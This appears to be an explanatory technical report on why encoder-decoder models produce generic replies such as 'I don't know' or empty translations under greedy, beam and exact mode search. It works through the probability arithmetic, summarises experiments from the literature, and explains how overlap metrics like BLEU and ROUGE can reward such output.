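# Generic outputs from encoder-decoder models under argmax decoding, and why automatic metrics reward them

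## Models, decoding rules and overlap metrics

In machine text generation, a generic output is a text that would suit many different inputs and so carries little information about any one of them. An early example comes from Smart Reply, a Google email feature that suggests three short answers to an incoming message. Google Research wrote that the prototype had a "propensity to respond with 'I love you' to seemingly anything". Google's engineers found no bug in the system, which they had trained to generate likely replies. "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" are all very common in email, so the system produced them when its confidence was low. Fortune (2015) reported that "I love you" was almost always one of the three suggestions.

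Smart Reply was an encoder-decoder model, in which one network encodes the input and a second generates the output. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) soon reported the same problem in dialogue research. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, they found that such models answered "I don't know" to all sorts of questions. The problem is more serious because these outputs often score well on the standard automatic metrics. The reason depends on how a model assigns probabilities to texts, how a decoding rule picks one of them, and what the metrics count.

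### Two architectures, one formula

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given an input x, a model assigns a probability to every possible output y = y₁ y₂ … yₙ by multiplying next-token probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

In the translation example in RBC Borealis' *Tutorial #6*, the encoder turns each word of the source sentence into a vector and combines the vectors into a hidden state that describes the whole sentence. The decoder receives this state and a special start marker, and returns a probability for every item in the vocabulary. The system selects one item and feeds it back as the decoder's next input, repeating until it produces an end marker. Older models compressed the input into one fixed-length vector. In the transformer, the dominant architecture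 since 2017, the decoder can instead attend to every position of the encoded input, and the encoder uses context from both the left and the right of each position.

A decoder-only model, the type behind ChatGPT and its rivals, treats input and output as one continuous text and has no separate encoder. The input x is the earlier part of that text, and each token can attend only to the tokens before it. The formula and the last step of the computation stay the same. The network gives each vocabulary item a score (a logit), exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. Every token therefore has a probability above zero, however absurd it would be in context.

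Training sets these probabilities from pairs of inputs and human-written outputs. The usual criterion is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model's parameters to make the sum of log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) over all training pairs as large as possible. At each position the model receives the words the human actually wrote so far, a practice known as teacher forcing, and the criterion looks only at the probability the model gave to the human's next word. (In use, the model has to continue from its own earlier words, a mismatch that can compound errors.)

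The log-probability is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best average score when its probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose 30 of every 100 people who get a certain kind of message answer "Thanks". If all other answers are treated as one class, a model that gives "Thanks" a probability of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while an overconfident model at 0.9 has a loss of 1.64. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.3, the true frequency. The loss does not measure whether "Thanks" is a useful reply to this particular message. Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that high probability means that an output is typical, not that it is correct. Aboulalaâ also warns against describing a language model as a predictor of the best next word. The model outputs a whole distribution, and choosing a word from it is a separate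 decision.

### Where encoder-decoders survive

Decoder-only models have largely replaced encoder-decoders for general-purpose work, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, though the older design can still have an edge where input and output are clearly separate. Translation and speech recognition are two such tasks. Meta's translation system for more than 1,600 languages, described in *Omnilingual MT* (2026), has an encoder-decoder version and a decoder-only version, both built on the decoder-only model LLaMA 3. Cohere sells a speech recogniser with 2 billion parameters, more than 90% of them in the encoder. The decoder has to run once for every token it writes, so keeping it small reduces the computation needed for transcription. Cohere released an Arabic version with the same design in July 2026. The distinction between the two designs has started to blur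 in speech recognition, since the most accurate English recognisers on Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* in November 2025 joined a speech encoder to a large language model that served as the decoder.

Google has continued to develop encoder-decoder models for text. In *T5Gemma*, Zhang, Suganthan and Hora (2025) wrote that encoder-decoders often excel at summarisation, translation and question answering, and cited their efficient inference and richer representation of the input. The successor, *T5Gemma 2* (2025), comes in three sizes, with 270 million, 1 billion or 4 billion parameters in each of the encoder and decoder, both initialised from the decoder-only Gemma 3. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) compares T5Gemma 2 and its ancestor T5 with decoder-only models of up to 550 billion parameters at turning knowledge graphs into sentences.

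Much of the classic work on generic outputs used far smaller and older networks than these. Li and colleagues trained a network in 2015 with four recurrent layers for encoding, four for decoding, and no attention. Results from such networks may not carry over to T5Gemma 2, let alone to a chatbot.

### From probabilities to a text

The most obvious way to choose an output from a distribution over texts is to take the most probable text, called the mode. Any rule that looks for the mode is a form of argmax decoding. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) uses the name MAP decoding, for "maximum a posteriori". Exhaustive search is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. In practice, people search for the mode approximately or sample from the distribution instead.

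The table below compares the common decoding rules on an invented example. Someone asks "Are you coming to dinner?", and the second column gives the model's probabilities for the first token of the reply. Each later column gives the probability of choosing each token under a different rule.

| First token | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k (k = 2) | Top-p (p = 0.8) | Greedy |
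|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 1 |
| I | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Sorry | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Maybe | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step. Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.40 as the first token and "I" has 0.30, so greedy search picks "Yes". After "Yes", the probability is spread over several continuations, and the most probable, "definitely", has 0.35. After "I", "will" has 0.85, "might" 0.10 and "can't" 0.05. Greedy search returns "Yes definitely", with a total probability of 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14. It misses "I will", which has a higher probability of 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255, because it chooses the first word without accounting for what follows.

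Beam search reduces that risk by keeping several unfinished texts at each step. With a beam width of 2, it keeps both "Yes" and "I", extends each with every possible next token, and retains the two most probable results, here "I will" and "Yes definitely". It then returns "I will", which is the most probable two-token reply in this example, since no reply that begins with "Sorry", "Maybe" or "Blue" can have a probability above 0.15. RBC Borealis gives 5 to 200 as the usual range of widths; a width of 1 is greedy search. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so longer texts tend to score lower, and many systems compensate by dividing the log-probability by a power of the length.

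Plain sampling, also known as ancestral sampling, draws each token with exactly the probability the model gave it, so "I will" appears about one time in four. It is the only one of these rules that reproduces the model's distribution, including its mistakes. Aboulalaâ puts the combined probability of the implausible tail at a few per cent per step. At 3%, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one bad draw, and the model conditions every later token on it.

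The remaining rules reshape the distribution before the draw. Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A value below 1 shifts probability toward the most probable tokens, and as T approaches zero the rule becomes greedy search. A value above 1 flattens the distribution, which in the example more than doubles the chance of "Blue". Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set is smaller when the distribution is more concentrated. On the first token, p = 0.8 keeps three candidates. After "I", it keeps only "will", which has a probability of 0.85, while top-k with k = 2 would also keep "might".

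The choice of decoding rule depends on the task. Beam search remains a good choice when the input largely determines the output, as in translation and speech recognition. Chat systems had mostly abandoned it by 2026, and Aboulalaâ describes top-p, usually combined with temperature, as their default. Greedy search is still common, and Welleck and colleagues note that Google used it in its report on the first Gemini models.

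### Scores that count shared words

To score an output automatically, researchers usually compare it with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) reviewed 110 papers from two 2023 conferences and counted 95 uses of BLEU and similar metrics and 92 of the ROUGE family. Measures of the diversity of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, came third with 55.

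BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced for machine translation in 2002, measures precision: the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It clips the counts, so an n-gram earns credit at most as often as the reference contains it. With pₙ for the clipped precision of n-grams, c for the length of the candidate and r for that of the reference, the usual version is

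BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4), with BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = exp(1 − r/c) otherwise

BP is the brevity penalty. It lowers the score of outputs that are too short, since a system could get perfect precision by outputting only the two or three words most likely to be correct. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set because a short sentence often shares no four-word sequence with its reference, and one zero precision makes the whole product zero.

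ROUGE began as a tool for summaries. The variant that matters most here, ROUGE-L, depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS), meaning the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed. Lin, in *ROUGE*, divides its length by the number of words in the reference to get recall R, and by the number in the candidate to get precision P, then combines them:

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

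With β = 1, this score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The summarisation contests of the time used a β so large that only recall counted. Word F1 is simpler and ignores word order. It counts the words the two texts share and takes the harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), of the resulting precision P and recall R.

Lin's example uses "police killed the gunman" as the reference. The table scores four candidates against it, the first two of which are Lin's. The BLEU scores count matches only up to word pairs, because no candidate shares three consecutive words with the reference.

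| Candidate | BLEU (n up to 2) | ROUGE-L (β = 1) | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| the gunman kill police | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| the gunman | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| the the the the | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only ROUGE-L's score reflects that the second candidate reverses who shot whom. The brevity penalty lowers the BLEU score of "the gunman" by almost two thirds, and clipping limits the last candidate to one match out of four.

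All three metrics credit a match on "the" as much as a match on "gunman". *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014), a metric for image captions, instead weights each n-gram by its share of the sentence multiplied by log(N / d), where N is the number of images in the dataset and d is the number whose reference captions contain that n-gram. With 1,000 images, an n-gram that appears in the captions of every image has a weight of log 1 = 0 and contributes nothing to the score. The log factor is 2.3 for an n-gram that appears for 100 images and 6.9 for one that appears for a single image. The score is the cosine similarity between the weighted n-gram vectors of the candidate and reference, averaged over all the references and over n-grams of one to four words.

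Distinct-n needs no reference. Li and colleagues defined it as the number of distinct n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number of words generated. If a system answers a hundred messages with "I love you", it has written 300 words, of which three are distinct, so its distinct-1 is 0.01. Their baseline model, trained on film subtitles, scored 0.0056, or one distinct word for about every 180 written. Words recur more as a text grows, so scores are only comparable between sets of similar size. Distinct-n also doesn't measure differences in meaning. "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue" share only one word, so a system that alternated between them would look more varied than it is.

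### Generic, repetitive, unvaried, cautious

People use "bland" or "boring" to describe several problems in machine text that have different causes. This report covers only generic output, which is text that fits many inputs.

Text is repetitive when the same words or phrases recur within a single output. Greedy search is prone to this because choosing a phrase once can make that phrase more probable later. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a text that gets stuck on "I see I see". Repetitive text can still be specific, for instance when a summary states the correct name of a company eleven times. Loops and stock phrases both lower distinct-n, so a low value is not enough to tell which of them is present.

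Low variety means that a model's outputs for the same input are too similar. RBC Borealis reprints captions that beam search produced for one photograph, in which a steam engine train is travelling "down train tracks", "down tracks", "through a forest" or "through a lush green forest". The captions are nearly interchangeable, but they aren't generic, because each would be wrong for a photograph without a steam train. Smart Reply also produced suggestions that were too similar, so Google built a second network to discard those with the same meaning. Such a filter can still leave a generic reply like "I love you" among three quite different suggestions.

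Cautious text, which hedges or declines to answer, can be very specific, as when a radiology system reports that the image is too dark to judge the lower left lung. Text can also be generic without being cautious, as "I love you" is. "I don't know" can be either generic or cautious. It is a stock phrase in reply to "How old are you?" but the right answer to a question about next year's weather. A single output rarely shows whether a model has a problem, since "I love you" is a good reply to some emails. The problem becomes visible only when the model gives the same reply to unrelated emails, such as one containing an invoice.

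## How a stock phrase becomes the most probable output

The most probable reply can still have a low probability. Suppose someone asks a dialogue model "What did you do today?" and the model gives the stock reply "Not much" a probability of 0.05. It gives each of 200 specific replies, such as "I took my son to the dentist", a probability of 0.004, and divides the remaining 0.15 among many even less probable replies. Plain sampling would return one of the 200 specific replies 80% of the time and "Not much" 5% of the time. An argmax decoder would return "Not much" every time, because it compares replies individually and 0.05 is greater than 0.004.

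Suppose a model gives the reply "Not much" a probability of 0.05 and divides 0.8 equally among 200 specific replies, so that each has 0.004. Picking the most probable reply then produces "Not much", even if the model is perfectly accurate and one person in twenty really gives that answer. In general, if K specific replies share a total probability m equally, each has m / K, so a stock reply with probability s is more probable than any of them when K is greater than m / s. Here m / s is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, so 17 specific replies would have been enough. Doubling their number from 200 to 400 would halve the probability of each without changing the probability of "Not much". A different question, such as "What are you reading?", has different specific replies, but "Not much" still fits, so the model can give the same output for unrelated inputs.

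Different wordings of one answer also divide its probability. Google Research reported near-identical suggestions from Smart Reply, such as "How about tomorrow?" and "Wanna get together tomorrow?". In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied this splitting in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are decoder-only models, on multiple-choice questions. In one question, about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, "whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option. Much of the probability goes to "bathtub", which is not on the list, so a bad option such as "puddle" can end up more probable than "whirlpool bath". Picking the most probable option therefore favours answers with few paraphrases. Holtzman and colleagues also noted that these models often give "I don't know" a high probability, so the effect is not limited to encoder-decoders.

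To correct for this, they divided each option's probability by the probability it has after a short prompt without the question. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but fell from 58% to 54% on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best continuation of a passage. The division also penalises answers that are simply common, so splitting may not account for the whole gain. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that splitting cannot change the winner if the unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. If one option has 0.6 and another has 0.2, the remaining 0.2 could raise the weaker option to 0.4 at most. No such limit applies in open conversation. In the "Not much" example, 95% of the probability lies outside the winning reply.

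### "I don't know" in film dialogue

Li and colleagues trained their baseline on 20 million pairs of consecutive lines from film subtitles and decoded with a beam width of 200. The table shows some candidate replies to three questions, with the log-probability of each reply averaged over its tokens. Values closer to zero mean a higher probability. They picked the more specific replies by hand from further down the lists.

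| Question | Top candidate | Some lower candidates |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | I don't know. (−0.86) | Nothing. (−1.06); I'm going home. (−1.09); I'm talking to you. (−1.10) |
| What is your name? | I don't know. (−0.91) | Oh, my god! (−0.97); My name is Robert. (−1.55); My name is John. (−1.58) |
| How old are you? | I don't know. (−0.79) | I'm fine. (−1.06); Twenty-five. (−1.64); Five. (−1.66); Eight. (−1.71) |

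Multiplying a reply's average log-probability per token by its number of tokens gives the log-probability of the whole reply. If each word, the full stop and the end marker count as one token, "I don't know" has a probability of about 1.9% as an answer to "How old are you?". "Twenty-five" and "Five" have about 0.7% each, and "Eight" has 0.6%. On this count, the three ages together are slightly more probable than "I don't know", and other ages must have had some probability too. The model therefore gave more probability to stating an age than to the stock phrase, but no single age came close to the phrase's probability.

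The averaging changes the ranking for "What are you doing?". By the same calculation, "Nothing" has a total probability of about 4%, against 1.4% for "I don't know", so a strict search for the most probable reply would have ranked "Nothing" higher. But "Nothing" is also a stock reply, so this would have been little improvement.

The phrase "I don't know" occurs in 0.45% of the training sentences, which Li and colleagues call a high rate for such a varied dataset. A system that reproduced this rate would use the phrase less than once in 200 replies. Instead, four strings made up 32% of the baseline's responses: "Oh my god", "I don't think that is a good idea", "I don't know" and "I don't know what you are talking about".

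Li and colleagues attribute generic replies partly to the frequency of stock phrases and the rarity of any one informative alternative. They also blame the objective, which favors replies that are probable given the message, regardless of how probable the message is given the reply. It is easy to guess the question from the reply "Twenty-five", while "I don't know" could follow almost anything. Their remedy, based on mutual information, uses both probabilities.

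### Changing the number of valid outputs

If splitting is the cause, a model that normally produces specific text should become generic when each input has many valid outputs. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tested this with translation. They trained a recurrent encoder-decoder on 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs, then repeated the training after randomly reassigning the German sentences in a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the pairs. They also trained the same kind of network on 221,000 samples of film dialogue for comparison. In the table below, word entropy measures how evenly the outputs use the vocabulary, so a low value means that a few words make up much of the text.

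| Training data | Output length, % of reference | Word entropy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue | 81 | 7.92 | 1.8 |
| Translation | 99 | 9.98 | 27.2 |
| Translation, 25% shuffled | 98 | 9.81 | 24.4 |
| Translation, 50% shuffled | 97 | 9.66 | 21.1 |
| Translation, 75% shuffled | 93 | 9.39 | 17.2 |
| Translation, 100% shuffled | 74 | 4.46 | 0.02 |

Shuffling made the outputs shorter and less varied, as expected, but most of the change came in the last step. The splitting argument can explain this. When three quarters of the pairs are wrong, correct translations keep about a quarter of the probability and the rest is spread over millions of unrelated sentences, so a correct translation can remain the most probable output. When all pairs are shuffled, the English sentence carries no information about the German one, so the experiment no longer separates the effect of many valid outputs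 from the effect of useless input. Wei and colleagues call many plausible replies one possible cause, which seems about right.

Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, removed information more gradually. They trained transformers on about 206,000 German–English sentence pairs from TED talks, cutting each German sentence to its first 90%, 80% and so on down to nothing, while leaving the English sentences whole. Given one complete German sentence, beam search produced a sentence in which "Peter Skillman introduced a design competition called 'The Marshmallow Child'" (the reference has "the marshmallow challenge"). Given the first 70%, it called the competition "The House". Given the first 40%, it left out Skillman and the competition and had the speaker "going to tell you a little bit about this". Given no German,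 it produced "And I said, 'Well, I'm going to show you a little bit.'" for every sentence.

Riley and Chiang describe the outputs as increasingly boring, though they measured only length and repetition. They also drew 1,000 random samples for each test sentence, and these were about as long as the references and no more repetitive, regardless of how much of the German was missing. The defects they measured were therefore in the most probable outputs, not in the distribution as a whole.

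These experiments also bear on a less common explanation, over-confidence. Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, plotted a dialogue model's next-word probabilities for one input and found that the highest probability tended to grow as the reply went on. They suspected that this made replies generic and suggested training methods that discourage confident predictions, but did not test them. One was label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct next word to all the others. Riley and Chiang trained with it in translation, where it flattened the distribution but hardly changed the length or repetitiveness of beam-search outputs. This did not test dullness in dialogue, but it gives little reason to expect label smoothing to make replies less dull. Flattening a distribution does not necessarily change which output is most probable. A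 stock phrase can also be the most probable output without over-confidence, as the accurate model with "Not much" at 0.05 shows.

### Weak use of the input

Jiang and de Rijke also reviewed three explanations from earlier work: a lack of variability in the model, an unsuitable objective, and too weak a signal from the input. The lack of variability nearly restates the problem, and the unsuitable objective is Li and colleagues' diagnosis. The weak signal is a separate claim with decent evidence behind it. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (2019), Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues altered the conversation history in ten ways on four datasets, for instance by removing or reordering turns or shuffling words. Both recurrent and transformer encoder-decoders were rarely sensitive to most of these changes.

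A model can make some use of the input and still produce a stock phrase. Li and colleagues' candidate lists contain names for the question about a name and ages for the question about age, so the input had clearly affected the probabilities, but not enough to change the top of the list. *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models* (Serban, Sordoni and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar pattern in a network trained on film scripts. Most of the network's beam-search outputs were generic, such as "I don't know" or "I'm sorry", while random samples from it contained many topic-specific words and often stayed on the subject. The paper gives no counts, but a network that ignored its input could have stayed on the subject only by chance.

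Splitting probably gets worse when a model makes little use of the input. K rises if the model picks up only that a message is a question, because it then has to spread its probability over the answers to all sorts of questions. Li and colleagues' baseline fits this pattern. It gave reasonable replies to simple messages such as "How are you doing?" but fell back on "I don't know what you are talking about" as messages became more complex.

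### Frequent phrases, averaging and length

The frequency of a stock phrase in the training data largely determines its probability, so removing such phrases from the data should make the model produce them less often. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019) tested this in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, using DailyDialog, a set of 90,000 utterances from everyday conversations. They computed the entropy of the messages that preceded each reply, which is high when the same reply follows many different messages, and the entropy of the replies that followed each message. They then trained transformers on the data after removing the most generic replies, the most open-ended messages, or both.

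Removing the generic replies, 7% of the data, raised the average output length from 8.6 to 10.9 words and the single-word version of BLEU from 0.142 to 0.161. Removing the open-ended messages, just under 6% of the data, left that BLEU score nearly unchanged at 0.139 and lowered distinct-2 from 0.149 to 0.130. These results support frequency as a cause, although removing generic replies barely changed distinct-2 and Csaky and colleagues did not ask people to judge the outputs. The results are weaker evidence against the role of open-ended messages, because the best filter counted exact repeats and could not detect an open-ended question that occurred only once. Of the 72,000 different messages, 60,000 occurred with only one reply.

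Serban and colleagues suspected that a network trained on too little data might learn only the most frequent utterances. Their own results make it doubtful that this is the full explanation. Pretraining on 5.5 million question–answer pairs greatly improved the network's predictions of test dialogues, but most of its top outputs were still generic. Li and colleagues had the same problem with 20 million pairs.

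Csaky and colleagues also repeat a common explanation, that a model has to learn some "average" of the different replies to a message. Taken literally, this describes a model trained on squared error, whose best single prediction for the equally common values 0 and 10 is 5. A model trained by maximum likelihood instead learns to give each value a probability of 0.5. If half of all people answer "I'm at work" and half "I'm in bed", the model can learn both replies without blending them. Serban and colleagues drew varied samples from their network, which is hard to explain if it had learned only an average.

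Something like averaging does happen with single words. Both of those replies start with "I'm", so "I'm" collects the probability of both. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, built a mathematical argument on this. They split the probability of a reply y to a message x into two factors, where S(y) is the set of words in the reply:

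p(y | x) = p(S(y) | x) × p(y | S(y), x)

The factor p(S(y) | x) covers word choice. When a message has K different replies in the data, maximum likelihood favours the words that several of them share, and the bound on the probability of each reply shrinks as 1/K. The factor p(y | S(y), x) covers word order. Wu and colleagues derive that, for an informative reply, training this factor mostly teaches the model which orders are grammatical, regardless of the message. The derivation assumes that words are independent given the message and that the number of messages a universal reply can answer grows in proportion to the dataset. These assumptions are strong, so the derivation is better read as an illustration than as a proof.

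Length alone cannot account for Li and colleagues' results, although shorter texts tend to be more probable. They ranked candidates by average log-likelihood per token, which removes the automatic advantage of short replies, and "I don't know" still beat the shorter "Five" and "Eight". "I don't know what you are talking about", one of the four most common strings, is eight words long. Length matters more indirectly, because specific details take extra words and each detail divides the probability among alternatives. "I'm going out" can continue with "for a walk", "with my sister" or many other phrases, while "I don't know" can end there.

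### Why translation suffers less

Wu and colleagues use a message about the film *Metropolis* to explain how dialogue differs from translation. One reply praises the film, another praises its director, and a third asks whether the film is based on a book. Two French translations of the same message differ only in the form of the verb. The researchers conclude that K is close to 1 in translation, so one output can have nearly all the probability.

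Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, trained the same transformer architecture for translation and for correcting grammar. The grammar model gave its most probable output 40% of the probability on average, and on one test set ten candidates covered more than half of the probability for about three quarters of the sentences. In translation, even lists of up to 1,000 candidates covered half of the probability for only a tiny fraction of sentences. The more the human references for a sentence differed from each other, the less probability the model's 100 best candidates covered, with a rank correlation of −0.53 for English–German translation.

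Translation models therefore also divide their probability among very many outputs, but these outputs share most of their content, so the most probable one will normally be about the right subject. A stock phrase also gets almost no probability. One of the German sentences in Riley and Chiang's data is about methane bubbling out of lakes in Alaska, and no competent translator would turn it into "I don't know". If the model gives that phrase a probability of one in a billion, then by the condition K > m / s with m = 0.8, it can be the most probable output only if there are more than 800 million equally probable translations.

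The same condition suggests that dialogue should become more like translation when the input leaves fewer plausible replies. Wei and colleagues point out that earlier turns or keywords have this effect, which may be why dialogue systems improve when they receive them. If the input also states that the person replying is called Robert, "What is your name?" has only a few likely answers, all containing "Robert".

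## What greedy and beam search do with the distribution

Greedy search and beam search often miss a model's most probable output, so a stock phrase can be that output and still never appear. If the first tokens A and B have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and their best continuations have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, greedy search picks A and returns an output with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A beam of 2 keeps both tokens and finds the output with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

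A search that misses the mode, the most probable reply, can return a more specific one. In the example about "What did you do today?", the reply "Not much" had a probability of 0.05 and each of 200 specific replies had 0.004. Suppose every specific reply consists of "I", one of ten equally probable verbs and one of twenty equally probable endings. The first token "I" then has a probability of 0.8, the sum over all 200 replies, so greedy search picks it and returns a specific reply, although "Not much" is more than twelve times as probable. A beam of 10 also misses "Not much", because after two tokens, ten beginnings such as "I took" have a probability of 0.08 each and fill the beam. A beam of 11 keeps "Not much" and returns it, because each complete specific reply has a probability of only 0.004.

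Greedy search doesn't avoid every stock phrase this way. It can easily reach "I don't know" because many specific replies also begin with "I".

Li and colleagues compared greedy search with a beam of 200 in dialogue, using networks trained on 23 million Twitter conversations. Greedy search had a distinct-2 of 0.148, against 0.107 for the wide beam, and a slightly higher BLEU score, 4.51 against 4.31. They explained that greedy search can give more varied replies "by increasing search errors", cases where the decoder misses the mode. The difference in BLEU is small, and they had chosen the test conversations partly for interesting replies, which disadvantages dull outputs. Greedy replies still weren't very varied. An older phrase-based system, trained on about twice as many conversations, had a distinct-2 of 0.351.

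### Near-duplicates and short outputs

A wider beam adds fewer real alternatives than its width suggests. When Li and colleagues asked their film-dialogue model for its name, the top three candidates from a beam of 200 were "I don't know.", "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir.", with almost equal scores. Unfinished texts compete on their probability so far, so the continuations of one probable beginning can take up many places. (Diverse beam search, a later variant, penalises candidates for resembling each other.)

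A wider beam also tends to find shorter outputs. In the example with A and B, the first-token probabilities add up to 0.9. Suppose the remaining 0.1 belongs to the end marker, which would make the output empty. Suppose also that each text needs four more tokens, including its own end marker, each with a probability of 0.7. The text starting with B then has a probability of 0.36 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.086 and the text starting with A has 0.20 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.048, so the empty output, with 0.1, is more probable than either.

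A beam of 2 excludes the empty output because A and B are both more probable than the end marker at the first step. A beam of 3 includes it. If the decoder sets finished texts aside and compares them at the end, as Li and colleagues' decoder did, it then returns the empty output. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens would prevent this, because the text starting with B would average −0.41 per token, against −2.30 for the empty output.

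### The empty translation

Real translation models behave much like this example. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, computed the exact mode for each sentence in an English–German news test set from 2015. Their method starts with beam search's output and explores the tree of possible texts one branch at a time. It abandons any branch that is already less probable than the best complete text so far, because adding a token always lowers a text's probability. The best complete text at the end is the mode. The table shows the results for a transformer on all 2,169 sentences.

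| Search | BLEU | Output length relative to reference | Sentences where search missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty string. Beam search scored well only because it usually failed to find the most probable translation, and even a beam of 100 missed it for 53.6% of the sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such a system needs "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they found highly unsatisfactory.

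An empty translation is the extreme case of a generic output, since it is the same for every input. The counting argument for stock phrases also applies to it. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that a Chinese–English model gave the empty translation a probability of about 1 in 10,000, which fell only to about 0.9 in 10,000 for longer sentences. If good translations share a probability of 0.8 equally, the empty one is more probable than any of them once there are more than 8,000 good translations. Thirteen independent choices between two synonyms give 8,192. Longer sentences allow far more, which explains why Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

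The problem occurred across architectures. The mode was empty for 47.7% of the sentences with a recurrent network, 41.2% with a convolutional one, and 25.8% with a larger and better transformer, so improving the model reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Forbidding very short outputs did not solve the problem either. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable translations were still only 30% to 50% as long. Dividing the log-probability by the length worked better. It raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 on about half of the test set, close to the 37.0 of an ordinary beam of 10. The most probable translation with exactly as many tokens as the reference scored 37.9. A real system wouldn't know that length, but the result suggests that the most probable texts of the right length include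 good translations.

Stahlberg and colleagues later tested how the effect of a wider beam depends on the task. In translation, BLEU peaked at a beam of 4 and then fell sharply, and a beam of 500 still missed the mode for more than 20% of sentences. In grammar correction, with the same architecture, quality levelled off, and every beam wider than 10 found the mode. An ungrammatical sentence usually has few sensible corrections, so one of them can easily be more probable than an empty or truncated output.

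Some search errors make the output worse. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) describes a Nahuatl translation system that cut some words off in the middle with a beam of 4. Widening the beam to 8 eliminated these errors on its test set of short inputs, because the complete word stayed in the beam long enough to overtake the fragment. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) reports that beam search also kept a language model from getting stuck in loops, since it could switch to another candidate when one began to repeat. Beam search can correct a mistake made by greedy search, but a wider beam can also find a worse output that greedy search and the narrower beam both missed.

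### What random samples show about the model

Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that bad output such as an empty translation is due in large part to searching for the mode, and doesn't prove that the model has learned to translate badly. They trained transformers to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, then compared random samples, beam-search outputs and human translations for held-out sentences. The samples were usually close to the human translations in length, while beam search mostly produced shorter text. The samples also generally matched the training data's frequencies of words and word pairs better than beam search did.

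Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, found the same pattern in other language pairs. The table gives the mean number of tokens per sentence, with a beam size of 5.

| Output | Danish–Esperanto | Azerbaijani–English | Belarusian–Russian | German–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 11.91 | 15.54 | 8.41 | 20.19 |
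| Random sample | 11.73 | 15.15 | 8.29 | 19.99 |
| Beam search, with length correction | 11.61 | 14.45 | 8.23 | 19.62 |
| Beam search, without correction | 11.21 | 13.62 | 8.20 | 19.08 |

The largest gap is in translation from Azerbaijani, where uncorrected beam search produced 12% fewer tokens than the human translators and random sampling produced under 3% fewer. Müller and Sennrich also found that beam search overused common words and underused rare ones, while samples had about the right proportions. Overusing common words makes text less specific even when it contains no recognisable stock phrase.

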